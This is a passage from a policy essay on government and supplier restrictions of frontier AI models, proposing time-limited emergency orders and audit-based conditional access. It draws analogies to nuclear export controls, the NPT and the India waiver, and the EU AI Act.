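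Customers should be able to appeal an exclusion themselves, because a supplier may not want to strain its relations with the US government for one customer. OpenAI, for example, accepted the limits on GPT-5.6 although it disagreed with them. A German hospital that lost access to Fable 5 in June had no part in the dispute between Anthropic and the Commerce Department, but depended entirely on Anthropic to argue its case.

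### Secrecy and emergencies

Some secrecy is easy to defend. If officials describe a weakness in a model's safeguards before the developer has fixed it, they show others how to exploit it. Giving reasons for an exclusion can also reveal sources. Telling an applicant that the NSA has read its owner's email would end the NSA's access. An attacker who knows which test score triggers a review could train a model to score just below it.

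The case for speed is also strong, because a model with hundreds of millions of users could do a lot of harm during a three-week hearing, and some harms, such as the theft of medical records, can't be undone. Critics of the administration accept much of this. De Mooy thinks security review before release is reasonable in principle, and the Center for American Progress grants that the action against Anthropic's models may have been legitimate. The center wants Congress to consider giving the president a clear power to restrict a model temporarily.

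A short interim order could meet most of these needs. Federal courts already have something similar in temporary restraining orders. A judge can issue one without hearing the other side, but it normally expires within 14 days unless the judge finds good cause to extend it. An interim order on an AI model could work like this:

1. It takes effect at once, and officials name the law they are using.
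2. Within a day or two, officials give the supplier their reasons in confidence.
3. The order lapses after 14 days unless an independent reviewer with a security clearance agrees to extend it.
4. To get an extension, officials must show that the model adds a danger beyond models that are still on sale, and that no narrower restriction would do.
5. When it ends, officials publish how long it lasted and, in general terms, why they issued it.

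Under these rules, Lutnick could still have stopped Fable 5 on the evening of 12 June, without publicly revealing anything about its safeguards. But he would have had to tell Anthropic what the problem was by the weekend. The reviewer could then have tested Anthropic's claim that other models could do the same things, which would probably have taken days rather than weeks. If the reviewer had confirmed the claim, the order would have lapsed on 26 June at the latest, five days before Fable 5 actually returned.

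A deadline would have shortened the shutdown by only five days, because the government settled fairly quickly in June. But it would have changed the bargaining, because Anthropic would have known that its models were coming back even if it promised nothing. A deadline would matter much more next time if officials were angrier or the supplier was too small to fly a team of engineers to Washington, as Anthropic did that weekend.

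Officials might evade the limit by issuing a new order every two weeks on slightly different grounds, so the statute should require the reviewer's approval before any second order against the same model. A dangerous model could also return because the order lapsed before officials finished their investigation. To prevent this, the reviewer could extend the order if officials asked for more time and showed that they had found something serious and were still working on it.

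Secret evidence is harder to deal with, because a supplier can't rebut a report it isn't allowed to read, and a reviewer who hears only the government's side will tend to believe it. The supplier could appoint a lawyer with a security clearance to see the evidence and challenge it. The lawyer might not be able to ask the supplier about the details, so this would be worse than an ordinary hearing, but much better than a letter without specifics.

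None of this justifies keeping the criteria for trusted partners secret for months. An emergency can explain why officials chose 20 customers in a hurry in June, and the risk of theft can explain why they don't publish the names, but a contractor in Ohio should still be able to find out what it would have to do to qualify.

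## Offering access in return for inspection

An appeal can help a customer whom a supplier excluded by mistake, but it does little for an applicant who refused a safety norm. She may later change her mind, so the supplier can tell her that she will get access once she accepts inspection. Countries that sell nuclear technology have made this kind of offer for more than fifty years.

### The bargain in the Non-Proliferation Treaty

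Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, the five countries that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) may keep their weapons but must negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. Every other member promises never to acquire nuclear weapons.

Under Article III of the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, published by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), members without nuclear weapons must let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspect all their peaceful nuclear activities, including those that use no imported material. Members may not supply nuclear material, or equipment designed to process it, to any country other than the five recognised nuclear-weapon states unless the material will be under inspection. Article IV recognises an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear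 energy and commits members to "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information.

A member country that accepts inspection can cite a promise of cooperation, even though no other country has to sell it a reactor. A firm that passes every check for a restricted AI model has no such promise and still depends on the supplier's discretion.

The treaty only required suppliers to insist on inspection of what they sold, so a country that had not joined could run an imported reactor under inspection while making bomb material in another plant. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, in which exporting countries coordinate their rules, largely closed this gap at a meeting in Warsaw. Its 27 members announced that they would make significant new exports to countries other than the five nuclear-weapon states recognized by the treaty only if the IAEA inspected all the buyer's current and future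 nuclear activities (Nuclear Suppliers Group, 1992). They kept an exception for items essential to the safe operation of existing plants.

Members are also supposed to tell one another when they refuse a sale, and not to sell the same goods to that buyer themselves, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) at a Glance*. Otherwise a buyer could try one supplier after another until one agreed.

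### India outside the treaty

India refused to join because it thought the treaty was discriminatory. It had a point, since the treaty lets the five countries keep their weapons only because they tested them early.

*U.S. Nuclear Cooperation with India* (Kerr, 2012) reports that the United States helped India's nuclear programme from the mid-1950s. American firms built power reactors at Tarapur, and the US supplied heavy water for a research reactor that Canada had supplied. In 1974, India used plutonium from the research reactor in a nuclear explosion, which it called peaceful. The US had told India that their agreement ruled out peaceful explosions too, but India had not accepted that reading.

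Congress responded in 1978 by requiring buyers of American nuclear exports to open all their nuclear plants to inspection. President Carter still sent two more shipments of uranium to Tarapur after the US nuclear regulator refused a licence. The House voted to stop him, but the Senate voted 48 to 46 to let him proceed. American supplies ended after 1980.

After the American cutoff, other countries supplied Tarapur. France provided fuel until it adopted the same condition in 1995. China, which was not yet in the suppliers' group, also supplied the plant, and Russia did so from 2001 to 2004. Russia was a member and cited the safety exception, although 32 of the 34 members had declared that the first Russian shipment would contradict Russia's commitments. The American cutoff achieved little while others were willing to sell, and the group's rule depended on its members interpreting the exception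 honestly.

### What India conceded

India tested nuclear weapons again in 1998. In July 2005 President George W. Bush promised to seek full civil nuclear cooperation with it anyway, as part of a wider partnership. Three years later the suppliers' group agreed by consensus that members could supply India's inspected civil plants even though its military ones stayed closed. The Nuclear Suppliers Group's *Text of the India-related waiver by the Nuclear Suppliers’ Group (NSG)* (2008) lists the steps that India had taken or promised:

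- separating its civil plants from its military ones and declaring the civil ones to the IAEA
- agreeing on inspection of the civil plants
- accepting an Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access, for those plants
- keeping technology for enriching uranium and extracting plutonium from countries that lack it
- setting up effective national export controls
- following the group's own guidelines
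- continuing its moratorium on nuclear tests and supporting talks on a treaty to end the production of bomb material

India counted 22 power reactors in its plan. The IAEA already inspected six, and India agreed to add eight more by 2014. It kept the other eight closed to inspectors, along with its fast breeder reactors, its enrichment plants and most of its facilities for extracting plutonium. It also left out some plants that did no military work, because they stood on strategically important sites. India alone decides whether a future reactor counts as civil.

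### Whether the exception rewarded refusal

Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association, an American campaign group, attacked the decision on the day the suppliers made it. Kimball (2008) argued that imported fuel would let India save its own scarce uranium for bombs, and that Pakistan would respond by making more bombs of its own. Inspectors cannot stop India from doing this by guarding the imported uranium, because the bomb programme benefits even if that uranium never leaves the inspected reactors.

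Other critics thought India had conceded too little. Robert Einhorn, an American arms control expert, told Congress that several of the pledges repeated existing positions. India's embassy said much the same about every pledge except the inspection of civil plants.

The exception was also unfair to countries that had kept the bargain. Japan had given up the option of nuclear weapons and opened all its plants to inspectors. India got similar cooperation while keeping its weapons and choosing which plants to open.

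The Bush administration replied that past policies had not worked, that India had mostly not shared its nuclear technology, and that India would be a useful ally against the spread of nuclear weapons. India could also have met the old condition for trade, full inspection, only by disarming while China and Pakistan kept their bombs. No Indian government was likely to do that, so the offer gave India little reason to change.

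The exception has since brought more of India's plants under inspection. The IAEA inspected 16 Indian reactors in April 2026, according to Business Standard's *Australia to Uzbekistan* (2026), and India had imported almost 19,000 tonnes of uranium for inspected reactors by 2025. But India operates 25 reactors, according to ETV Bharat's *Uranium From Australia Will Boost India's Nuclear Energy Plans* (2026), so about nine remain closed to inspectors. Kerr also reports that China, which had reportedly preferred general criteria to an exception for one country, agreed to build two more reactors in Pakistan.

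The exception rewarded India's refusal, but it also got India to open eight reactors to inspectors that it had kept closed while trade was restricted. The suppliers' bigger mistake was bargaining badly. They could have insisted that India stop making bomb material, and they could have put in writing the penalty for another nuclear test.

Instead, the agreement refers to a general guideline. Pacific Forum (2019) explains that it has members meet after a test and decide by consensus whether to end supply. A single friendly member could therefore block a joint cutoff, though each of the others could still stop selling. Japan stated that ending trade would be the "logical consequence" of a test. India's governing party was less concerned, and its spokesperson said fuel reserves would keep the reactors running even if other countries stopped supplying them. The US had promised to support such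 a reserve but denied that the promise was meant to protect India from the consequences of testing.

After Australia signed a nuclear agreement with India in 2014, the two governments took until July 2026 to settle the administrative arrangements. Australia supplied a small sample of uranium in 2017, but regular sales did not follow. Sharma reports in *Australia uranium exports* that Australians were concerned about how India would account for their uranium and whether it might mix inspected material with uninspected material.

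### Whether denial slowed weapons programmes

Nicholas Miller argued in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014) that sanctions have not stopped nuclear weapons programmes already under way. But he found that they have deterred countries from starting programmes since the late 1970s, when the US Congress made the threat credible. This success is easy to miss because lists of sanctioned countries leave out governments that dropped the idea of a bomb for fear of sanctions and include only those that cared least about them.

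But the effect of American sanctions is hard to isolate. One reviewer of Miller's work, writing for ISSF, a forum for scholars of international security, points out that the suppliers' group was restricting the market in the same years.

Denying technology has a worse record than threatening sanctions. In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, Kemp (2014) studied 21 national programmes to develop centrifuges, the machines most often used to enrich uranium for weapons, and interviewed technical directors from nearly a dozen countries. He told MIT News' *3 Questions* that the technical barrier gradually disappeared in the 1970s and 1980s as ordinary manufacturing improved. The barrier still mattered for countries that could not run a research programme well, such as Libya and possibly Iraq. Others, including Italy and Sweden, developed centrifuges and then chose not to build bombs,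 which suggests that motives mattered more than access to the machines.

Denial may also have encouraged domestic programmes. Sixteen of the 22 reactors in India's plan were indigenous, and inspectors had no access to any of them until India agreed to open some. India might have built its own reactors anyway, because it valued its independence. Once it had, foreign suppliers had nothing to withdraw from those reactors and no right to inspect them.

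Supplying a country with civil nuclear technology can improve oversight and give the supplier leverage. Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, accepts that civil nuclear programmes improve a country's ability to make weapons, but argues that they also make a secret weapons programme more likely to be detected. Bell (2023) counts leverage over other countries' civil nuclear programmes among the successes of American policy. A country with no foreign reactors has less to lose by refusing inspection.

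If a supplier has shut out an AI developer, and the developer works with open-weight models on its own machines, it has nothing to lose by ignoring the supplier's rules. This is an argument for offering developers conditional access.

### Meta, xAI and the EU's code of practice

The European Union controls access to a large market, though it does not supply a leading AI model. Since August 2025 its AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models, which can do many tasks, to document them and adopt a copyright policy. Developers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce "systemic" risks, such as a model helping people make weapons, and report serious incidents.

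In July 2025 the European Commission published a voluntary code of practice that gives more detail on how to comply with the AI Act. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Most of the leading American developers signed it, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

Meta declined to sign the code. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, wrote that the code created legal uncertainty and included measures that went far beyond the Act. He thought the code would slow the development of advanced AI in Europe and hurt European companies that build on such models. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. It called the copyright provisions an overreach and said other parts of the Act and code would harm innovation.

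xAI's partial signature shows why a supplier should ask which norm a developer has refused. The safety chapter commits developers to having outside evaluators test their riskiest models, with some exceptions. xAI accepted this and refused rules on copyright, which have little to do with preventing a disaster. Meta did not accept the safety chapter, but its stated complaint was about the code going further than the law, and it may have been willing to do everything the law required.

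Neither company broke the Act by declining to sign. A developer that doesn't sign the code has to show the Commission in some other way that it complies with the Act, and the Commission has warned that it may ask such developers for more information. A signature doesn't guarantee compliance, since a company can sign the code and then skip the tests. Meta and xAI are still bound by the Act, whereas India was not bound by the treaty it declined to join.

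### The Commission's power to restrict a model

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026, though models already on sale a year earlier have until August 2027 to comply. It can demand documents and test a model itself or through independent experts, using the programming interface or the source code. It can then ask a developer to comply with the Act, to reduce a serious risk the tests revealed, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A developer that fails to comply faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

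The Act also gives the developer a way to keep its model on the market. The Commission may first open a "structured dialogue". If the developer of a high-risk model offers to reduce the danger, the Commission can make that offer binding and close the matter. For example, a company that had refused outside testing could commit to a test before each major release. This is better than waiting for the company to admit that it was wrong, because the Commission needs only the tests.

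The Commission does not appear to have restricted a model under these powers yet, so it is unclear how it would treat a large developer that refused access to the Commission's testers, or how the US government would react if that developer were American. A recall would also achieve little against an open-weight model that people had already downloaded.

### Proposals for conditional access

Several proposals would apply the nuclear bargain to AI, using chips or the benefits of AI as the reward.

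*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack, Reuel and colleagues, 2023) proposes an international body that would certify countries instead of individual companies. The body would check whether a country's rules for AI developers meet agreed standards and whether the country enforces those rules. In *Chips for Peace* (2024), Cullen O'Keefe, a lawyer who works on AI policy, borrows from "Atoms for Peace", President Eisenhower's 1953 plan for sharing civil nuclear technology. Under his proposal, the United States and its allies would regulate their own AI industries, share the benefits of safe AI, and keep chips from countries that would undermine the arrangement.

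In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei proposed that a coalition of democracies try to gain a lead in powerful AI and offer the benefits to more and more countries in return for their support. He hoped that even the coalition's adversaries would eventually find it better to accept the offer than to compete.

| Proposal | Condition | Reward | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trager and colleagues | Pass an international body's check on national AI rules | Trade with other certified countries | Bans on imports that rely on uncertified AI, and possibly on exports of chips |
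| O'Keefe | Regulate one's own AI industry for safety | A share in the benefits of safe AI | Export controls on chips and cloud computing |
| Amodei | Support the coalition's strategy for promoting democracy | A share in the benefits of powerful AI | Denial of chips to adversaries, backed by military superiority |

The certification proposal is closest to the nuclear model, because a country can find out which standard it has failed and correct it. It is also more practical than having the international body inspect every company, since national regulators do most of the work. But a national regulator may be lenient with a national champion, so the international body would have to inspect some developers itself. O'Keefe's condition would need similar checks, or a member could pass a strict law and never enforce it.

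Amodei's condition concerns politics more than safety. An autocracy that opened every data centre to inspectors could still fail to qualify, while a democracy with careless AI companies might be accepted. He could reply that inspections cannot make a powerful autocracy safe, and that a government that jails its critics should not get better tools for finding them. That is a good reason to withhold some models, but it gives such a government no reason to accept inspection. His proposal, like Anthropic's ownership rule, would also help the company commercially.

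Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, explains why rival countries might accept limits. In his illustrative example, each of two countries thinks there is a 50% chance of human extinction if it builds superintelligence first, 60% if the other does, and 10% if both go slowly. Racing looks better if the other country is racing, but if the other is going slowly, racing raises the risk from 10% to 50%, so it may be better to go slowly too. Each country would accept limits if it trusted the other to keep them, and inspection could provide some of that trust. A government that doesn't believe in the danger wouldn't have this reason to slow down.

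Carlsmith also worries that international limits on AI could concentrate power. A group of countries that controls the chips could first ask for safety tests and later demand trade concessions or votes at the United Nations. An excluded country has more reason to trust the offer if the conditions are in a treaty and the inspectors don't work for the countries selling the chips.

### Uranium, chips and models

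Nuclear inspection works partly because the material is physical. Inspectors can weigh it, seal it, film it and compare the amounts entering and leaving a plant. They also know roughly how large a loss matters, because the IAEA treats about 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for one bomb. But copying a model's weights leaves the original in place, so an inspector who counts files will find nothing missing.

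| | Nuclear material | Advanced chips | AI models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the user copy it? | No | No, without a very advanced factory | Yes, cheaply, once someone has the weights |
| Can inspectors count it? | Yes, by weight | Yes, though smuggled chips are easy to hide | Only copies that someone declares or finds |
| What can they verify? | Whether material has gone missing | Where the chips are; what they compute is harder to establish | Tests and logs, if the developer provides them |
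| How many suppliers? | 48 governments in the suppliers' group | Very few firms | A few leading developers, with open-weight models months behind |

NTI's *Nuclear Suppliers Group* lists 48 member governments. Each can license exports in its own way, which is how Tarapur kept getting fuel. Chips are easier to control because, as Carlsmith notes, they come from a very specific supply chain. The US rule of November 2026 on overseas computing already uses that advantage, but its criteria are who owns a customer and how much computing power the customer wants, not whether the customer accepts safety tests.

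A supplier can withdraw a model more easily than uranium, as long as the model stays on the supplier's machines. A reactor can run for months on fuel it already has, but access through a programming interface ends when the supplier closes the account. A customer can still build up something like India's fuel reserve by collecting a model's answers and training its own model on them, so the supplier should limit how many answers a returning customer can collect before inspectors have checked how it uses them.

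Kimball's objection about India's uranium applies to AI too. If a developer gets a supplier's model for its inspected customer service department, it can move its own engineers and chips from that department to an uninspected laboratory, even if the model's answers never reach the laboratory. A supplier worried about the laboratory has to ask for inspection of the whole company, as the 1992 rule required for countries. That would be excessive for a chat product but reasonable for a model that can break into well-protected systems.

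### A workable way back in

Suppose a software company in Toronto trains its own models and also uses a supplier's restricted model. The company refuses to let anyone check whether its training data includes the restricted model's answers, so the supplier cuts it off. A year later, the company wants access again.

The supplier should first write down what the company has to do to get access. This should be a specific task the company can agree to and finish, such as letting an auditor search its training data for answers from the supplier's model, rather than a vague demand like "restore our confidence." A supplier that will never serve a competitor should say so instead of asking for audits that cannot lead to access.

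The auditor should work for neither company, because a developer's training data is among its most valuable secrets and the supplier is its competitor. The auditor could search the data on the developer's premises and report only whether it found answers from the supplier's model and roughly how many. The developer would have to pay for some of this, but the supplier should accept a cheaper check if the developer is a small firm that makes few requests.

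The supplier must then keep its promise. CNAS (2019), a Washington think tank, argues that the United States has made its offers to other countries less believable. Iraq dismantled its weapons programmes after the Gulf War of 1991, but crippling sanctions stayed in place and the US invaded in 2003. A deal with North Korea froze its plutonium programme for eight years. CNAS says that the US did not keep its side of the deal and that North Korea then began a secret enrichment programme, after which the US abandoned the deal. A government that watched either case could conclude that it would give something up by accepting inspection and get nothing in return. The Toronto company needs a date by which the supplier will restore access if the audit finds no problem, and an independent body to complain to if the supplier misses that date.

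Access can return in stages. The company might get the ordinary programming interface when it signs the agreement, the restricted model after a clean first audit, and higher limits after a second. Each stage gives the company something to lose. The agreement should also state the consequences of a breach clearly, which the India exception did not do. For example, the company might get a warning for late paperwork and lose access for two years for hiding training data.

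A customer asked to accept an audit will probably go to a competitor that offers a similar model without one. Nuclear exporters deal with this problem by telling each other which exports they have refused. But AI companies that jointly exclude a customer risk breaking competition law, and a shared list of people turned away by vetting would consist mostly of harmless people. A public body could instead set the same audit condition for every supplier of models above a certain capability, so that suppliers would not need to share such a list.

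Customers who accepted audits from the start should not get worse terms than the Toronto company, which held out. If the supplier agrees to a less intrusive audit for that company, it should offer the same audit to everyone who presents the same risk. Otherwise its most careful customers will learn that refusing and negotiating would have got them better terms.

No audit could show what the German car-seat maker would do under orders from Beijing. The supplier can still offer the company the ordinary model at a modest volume, because a secret order would then yield little and the supplier could close the account as soon as the pattern of requests changed.
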